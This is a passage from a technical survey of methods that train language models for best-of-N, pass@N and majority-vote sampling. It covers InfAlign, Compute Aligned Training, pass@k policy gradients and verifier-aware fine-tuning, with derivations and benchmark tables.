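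The same calculation can combine several rewards. Suppose each response is a number y between 0 and 1. Some users want a number near 0, with reward 1 − y², and others want one near 1, with reward 1 − (1 − y)². Training on the average reward produces a model that always answers 0.5, which gives every user a reward of 0.75. Takakura and colleagues show that if each user instead picks the better of two samples, the best policy spreads its answers evenly between 0 and 1. The average reward rises to 0.83, although a single sample from this policy would average only 0.67.

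InfAlign proves that its method converges to the optimum for best-of-N as the number of responses sampled per prompt grows. The bound on the error is too loose to be informative at the eight responses per prompt used in the experiments, so only the experimental results support the method at that size.

In one experiment, Mistral 7B was trained with two rewards, one for responses of 50 tokens and one for responses of 150. Standard GRPO produced medium-length responses. Training for best-of-N produced a mixture of short and long responses, and the split became sharper as N increased.

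A more realistic test used Alpaca 7B with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, a target divergence of 0.1 nats, and larger Qwen models as judges. The new method did no better than standard GRPO with single samples, but it offered better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness with best-of-4. A different team thus found, on open models, the pattern that Balashankar and colleagues predicted. The test does not show how large the benefit would be with a single reward, because keeping a variety of responses is especially valuable when two rewards compete.

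## Training directly on the outcome of many samples

InfAlign chooses a transformed reward before training. The other remedy is to train the model by following the gradient of the sampling procedure's success rate. Unlike InfAlign's fixed transformations, this also works for majority voting.

### What one response is worth to the procedure

Suppose a system draws N responses and its procedure succeeds with probability S. If training raises the probability of response y by a tiny amount ε, each of the N draws has an extra chance ε of being y. To first order, S therefore changes by ε times

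N × P(the procedure succeeds, given that one of the N draws is y).

Ousherovitch and Tewari derive this identity for procedures that depend only on how often each answer appears. Raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others, so only the differences between these values affect training.

For pass@N, a correct response has the value N, because one correct sample guarantees success. A wrong response has the value N[1 − (1−p)ᴺ⁻¹], because the other samples may still succeed. The difference, N(1−p)ᴺ⁻¹, is the weight for pass@N. A small increase in p raises pass@N by approximately this weight times the increase. The table gives the weight for N = 16. Its last two columns show how fast pass@1 and pass@16 rise if training increases the log-odds of success, log[p/(1−p)], at the same rate on every problem.

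| Success rate p | Weight | Rise in pass@1 | Rise in pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.8 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

The weight is largest on the hardest problems, but a model that rarely solves a problem has few correct responses to learn from. Training on the outcome of N samples therefore makes its fastest progress when p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is 1/(N+1), or about 6% for N = 16. Single-sample training makes its fastest progress at p = 0.5, where pass@16 is already almost 100%.

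In a majority vote, suppose the correct answer needs k votes to win. One sample changes the result only if the other N−1 samples contain exactly k−1 correct answers, so the weight is

N × C(N−1, k−1) × pᵏ⁻¹ (1−p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Learning is concentrated on problems where the vote is close. With N = 16 and k = 5, the weight peaks at p = 27%.

For best-of-N, let u be the share of the current policy's responses that score lower than a response y. A small increase in y's reward counts N uᴺ⁻¹ times as much as it would with a single sample, because y is returned only when the other N − 1 samples all score lower. With N = 16, this factor is 13.8 for a response at the 99th percentile and 0.0005 for one at the median.

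### Compute Aligned Training

Ousherovitch and Tewari use these weights in training. In reinforcement learning, they multiply each response's usual update by the weight. In supervised fine-tuning, they replace the loss −log p with −log S, which multiplies the weight by p/S and reproduces Direct Coverage Optimization for pass@N. Both methods require calculating only one extra number per response.

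With GRPO, the weight must be applied after the algorithm has normalised the rewards. If the weight were part of the reward, dividing by the spread of rewards within each group would largely cancel it.

Their main supervised experiment is the direct-answer test on Mistral 7B mentioned earlier, which used 5,000 training problems from MATH and 500 test problems. All the models had the same two epochs of ordinary training, followed by three epochs with different losses.

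| Training objective | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8% | 37.9% | 53.7% | 59.8% |
| Pass@4 | 15.2% | 39.9% | 57.5% | 63.8% |
| Pass@16 | 14.5% | 40.3% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Pass@64 | 13.5% | 38.7% | 59.3% | 67.6% |

The standard errors are about 1.6 points for pass@1 and 2.2 points for pass@64. The 7.8-point gain in pass@64 is therefore fairly secure, but the 2.3-point loss in pass@1 could be partly chance.

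For majority voting, they trained on full solutions to the easier MATH problems. The gains were much smaller:

| Votes in training and testing | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained for the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 23.3% | 24.8% |
| 16 | 23.6% | 25.9% |
| 64 | 23.9% | 24.9% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so none of these gains is convincing on its own. A paired comparison would be more precise because the models answered the same problems, but the published standard errors are for each model separately.

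In reinforcement learning with GRPO, training for pass@16 raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0% and left pass@1 at 8.3%. The reason for the gain is less clear, because the paper's appendix calculates p as the probability of the sampled text rather than the model's success rate on the problem. A 100-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 95% has a probability of 0.6% as a whole, even if the model solves the problem half the time. The paper's version of the weight would then be 0.96, while using the true success rate would give about 0.0002. If the code follows the appendix, nearly all long solutions receive the same weight, and the method differs little from ordinary GRPO.

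With 16 votes, the majority-vote version raised accuracy from 19.2% to 23.0% when trained for four votes and to 20.9% when trained for eight. The standard errors were again close to 2 points.

One experiment trained ProtGPT2, a language model that writes protein sequences, for best-of-N sampling. The reward depended on the share of water-repelling amino acids. It had a low peak at 35%, a high peak at 75% and a penalty in between, so ordinary training tended to settle on the low peak. Training for best-of-8 raised the average reward of one sample from 3.2 to 9.8, and of the best of eight from 6.5 to 12.1. In a second task, where the right share depended on the prompt, training for best-of-8 lowered the single-sample reward from 7.3 to 5.7 but raised the best of eight from 8.3 to 9.4. These rewards are exact, so the experiments test the objective without errors from an unreliable scorer.

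### When the other answers matter

For pass@N, the success rate p alone determines S. With voting, S also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a system takes nine votes, each correct with probability 0.2. If the wrong answers are all the same, the correct answer needs five votes to win, and the weight is 0.41. If the wrong answers all differ, two votes are enough, and the weight is 3.0.

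Compute Aligned Training approximates this distribution with a "diagonal approximation", which keeps the effect of a response's own probability on its chance of selection and ignores the effects of other responses' probabilities. For voting, it also replaces the comparison of vote counts with a threshold k. In fine-tuning, k is a fixed fraction of N, which Ousherovitch and Tewari chose by trial. With 64 votes, a threshold of 25% did slightly worse than ordinary training, while 40% did better. In reinforcement learning, they estimate k from the most common wrong answer among the sampled responses.

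They measured the size of the dropped terms on 81 problems with eight votes. The approximation overstated the gradient by 23.6% on average, although the paper's main text warns that it may underestimate the signal. A lower learning rate would correct this error if it were uniform. But the calculation assumes that as the correct answer gains probability, all wrong answers lose it in proportion to their current share. If training instead takes probability from rare wrong answers and leaves the most common one unchanged, the correct answer may gain probability without winning more votes. The measurement also used the real voting rule, so it doesn't show how much harm a badly chosen k does.

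In a small experiment, adding a loss that lowers the probability of alternative tokens raised 64-vote accuracy to 18.2%, compared with 17.6% for the standard vote objective and 16.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

For best-of-N, the approximation overstated the gradient by about 26% in the protein model. The basic formula also multiplies the raw reward by the weight, so adding a constant to every reward would change the update even though it can't change which policy is best. Applying the weight after GRPO has centred the rewards avoids this.

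### Estimating the gradient from a group of responses

Tang and colleagues estimate the gradient without a formula for S. They draw k responses, run the procedure on all of them, and then rerun it k times, leaving out a different response each time. A response's advantage, the number that multiplies its update, is the result with all k responses minus the result without that response. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average equals the true gradient, and it works for any procedure that can score a group of responses.

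The drawback is that most groups provide no training signal. For pass@k with right-or-wrong answers, a response has a nonzero advantage only if it is the group's only correct one. With k = 8 and p = 0.5, this happens in about 3% of groups. For a majority vote, removing one response can change the result only when the vote is close.

A second version subtracts the group's average advantage from each response's advantage. This reduces noise and gives wrong responses a negative signal, but it introduces bias. For pass@k, the modified updates follow the gradient of pass@(k−1), so training for eight samples becomes training for seven, which makes little difference.

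Their clearest results came from training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on competitive programming problems with k = 8. The table shows results on the CodeContests test set.

| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 26.2% | 35.1% | 39.8% |
| Pass@8 policy gradient, unbiased | 20.6% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 24.9% | 34.6% | 41.1% |
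| Pass@8 PPO, biased version | 22.6% | 45.1% | 56.3% |

The benefit depended on how hard the problems were. On MATH, the 70-billion-parameter model already solved about 90% of the training problems within four attempts, and ordinary training remained competitive. On a harder mathematics dataset, training for pass@4 clearly improved pass@4, although this was measured on the training problems.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, reduce the waste by drawing n responses and averaging over every possible subset of size k. If c of the n responses are correct, a correct response receives the reward k/n and a wrong one receives

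(k/n) × [1 − C(n−1−c, k−1) / C(n−1, k−1)].

Wrong responses are rewarded because the bracket estimates the chance that the other k−1 samples contain a correct answer, as the general identity requires. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) compares this estimator with one that only reweights the usual update. The two agree on average but differ in how they distribute credit within a finite batch.

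Another 2025 method, Pass@k Training, also considers all subsets but then divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. The next table compares the gap between the training signals for a correct and a wrong response, calculated with the formulas in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) for n = 8 and k = 4.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Walder and Karkhanis | Pass@k Training |
|---|---|---|
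| 1 | 0.29 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0 |

Both methods still learn from problems solved more than once. The division in Pass@k Training gives relatively more weight to problems the model already solves fairly often, so the updates no longer follow the gradient of average pass@k.

On MATH, Walder and Karkhanis trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for pass@8 and raised pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4%, compared with 44.8% for the method of Tang and colleagues. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, pass@16 was 56.8% for ordinary training, 61.9% for the new method and 58.6% for the older one. The standard errors were below one point but, as in many of these papers, the team proposing the new method also ran the older one.

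The subset method extends to graded rewards by averaging the highest reward in each subset. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes another estimator for graded rewards, designed to make training more stable by keeping the average advantage at zero.

### Training for a learned checker

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, train models for pass@N and for the case where a learned verifier selects the response. In the second case, the reward depends on whether the selected response is correct, so the model can learn to avoid errors that the verifier tends to miss.

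For general rewards, the paper closely approximates the best-of-N distribution by tilting the model's distribution by the win rate, as described in the best-of-N section. This makes the gradient tractable but slightly biased. For right-or-wrong rewards with a perfect verifier, the paper derives the exact gradient. One version uses only correct responses and gives them the same weights as Direct Coverage Optimization. The paper describes a second version, which also uses wrong responses, as moving probability away from the wrong ones. However, the printed formula gives wrong responses a positive weight, and its two terms add up to the correct gradient only if that weight is positive.

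With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on MATH, training through the verifier raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. Training with the true reward in place of the verifier raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%. Models trained with the true reward improved much less when the learned verifier selected the answers, and the model trained through the verifier improved little on pass@32.

### What the gains cost

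The usual price is a weaker single sample. The table compares ordinary training with training for many samples, in that order in each cell.

| Study and model | Trained for | Pass@1 | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ousherovitch and Tewari, Mistral 7B | Pass@64 | 15.8% → 13.5% | Pass@64: 59.8% → 67.6% |
| Tang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Pass@8 | 26.2% → 20.6% | Pass@100: 39.8% → 51.8% |
| Walder and Karkhanis, Gemma 2 9B | Pass@8 | 22.2% → 20.7% | Pass@16: 42.6% → 48.4% |
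| Walder and Karkhanis, Llama 3.1 8B | Pass@8 | 51.2% → 48.6% | Pass@16: 56.8% → 61.9% |

Training with a multi-sample objective doesn't always reduce single-sample accuracy. On hard problems from TACO, another programming benchmark, Tang and colleagues' biased method with PPO raised pass@100 from 11.1% to 21.3% and pass@1 from 7.3% to 7.7%. Chow and colleagues saw single-sample accuracy rise from 22% to 26%, but they were comparing against the base model, not a model trained for single samples. A multi-sample objective can help single samples indirectly, by making the model find correct answers to problems it would otherwise never solve during training. Walder and Karkhanis report that gradually changing k during training can improve both pass@1 and pass@k.

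Ordinary training doesn't always reduce coverage either. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), standard GRPO raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's pass@1 from 19.2% to 42.6% and its pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%. The paper's own method, designed to learn from responses generated by earlier versions of the model, reached 46.6% and 73.9%. These results come from one training run per method and use at most 32 samples, far fewer than the 256 at which Yue and colleagues measured a decline.

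A wrong guess about N seems to do little harm as long as the deployed system draws several samples. The models that Tang and colleagues trained for eight samples had their largest lead at 100 samples. In the Mistral experiment, all three multi-sample objectives beat ordinary fine-tuning at eight samples or more. Ousherovitch and Tewari also compare the supervised weights for different N and predict where one model should overtake another. They predicted that training for 16 samples would overtake training for four at pass@8. The results fit this prediction, but the lead was only 0.4 points, well within the error.

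Large values of N also make training noisier. For pass@N in reinforcement learning, the weight on a very hard problem approaches N, so that problem's contribution to the variance can grow with N². With a target of 16 samples, training with the raw weight gave a pass@32 of 37.2%, compared with 40.0% when the weight was multiplied by p/S. Multiplying by p/S reduces the noise but underweights the hardest problems by up to a factor of N.

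Drawing more responses in training would give better estimates but take more compute. Ousherovitch and Tewari's method can target 100 samples while drawing four, which they present as an advantage, but four responses give a poor estimate of a small p. If the true p is 0.02, the weight for pass@64 should be 18. But if one of the four responses is correct, the estimate of p is 0.25, and the weight is less than one in a million. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k samples.

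The checker may matter more than any of these choices. Before training, the small Gemma model in Chow and colleagues' experiments was right 22% of the time with one sample, and at least one of 32 samples was right 60% of the time. Using the learned verifier to select an answer raised accuracy to only 26.8%, about an eighth of the possible gain. With a checker this weak, training that raises pass@32 mostly produces correct answers that the system fails to select.

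### Whether a higher temperature would do as well

Raising the temperature also makes samples more varied, without any training. In the earlier example with two possible answers, it recovers the entire gain. A model that gives the answers 60–40 odds reaches the best odds for N samples at a temperature of N − 1, which is 7 for eight samples.

A real response has many tokens, and in most positions only one or two choices are sensible. A temperature of 7 would flatten the probabilities there too and turn the text into nonsense. Temperature is also the same for problems the model has mastered and problems it can't solve, whereas the training weights differ between them.

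Chow and colleagues tested their trained models and the base model at temperatures of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5. The trained models outperformed the base model at every temperature, both in pass@N and in best-of-N with the learned verifier, so changing the base model's temperature within this range didn't match the gain from training. The best temperature for pass@N rose with N. With the learned verifier, lower temperatures generally worked better, because the verifier sometimes chose the bad responses that a high temperature produced.

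This test doesn't include the most relevant alternative, a model trained for single samples and then sampled at a higher temperature. Yue and colleagues tested such a model, but compared it with the base model, not with a model trained for many samples. Ousherovitch and Tewari don't test a higher temperature as an alternative.

Walder and Karkhanis tested a related shortcut, a training bonus for entropy, which rewards variety whether or not it helps to solve problems. With Gemma 2, the bonus raised pass@16 from 42.6% to 44.0%, about a quarter of the gain from training for pass@8, but lowered pass@1 by almost as much. With Llama 3.1, it again achieved about a quarter of the gain in pass@16 and lowered pass@1 slightly more.
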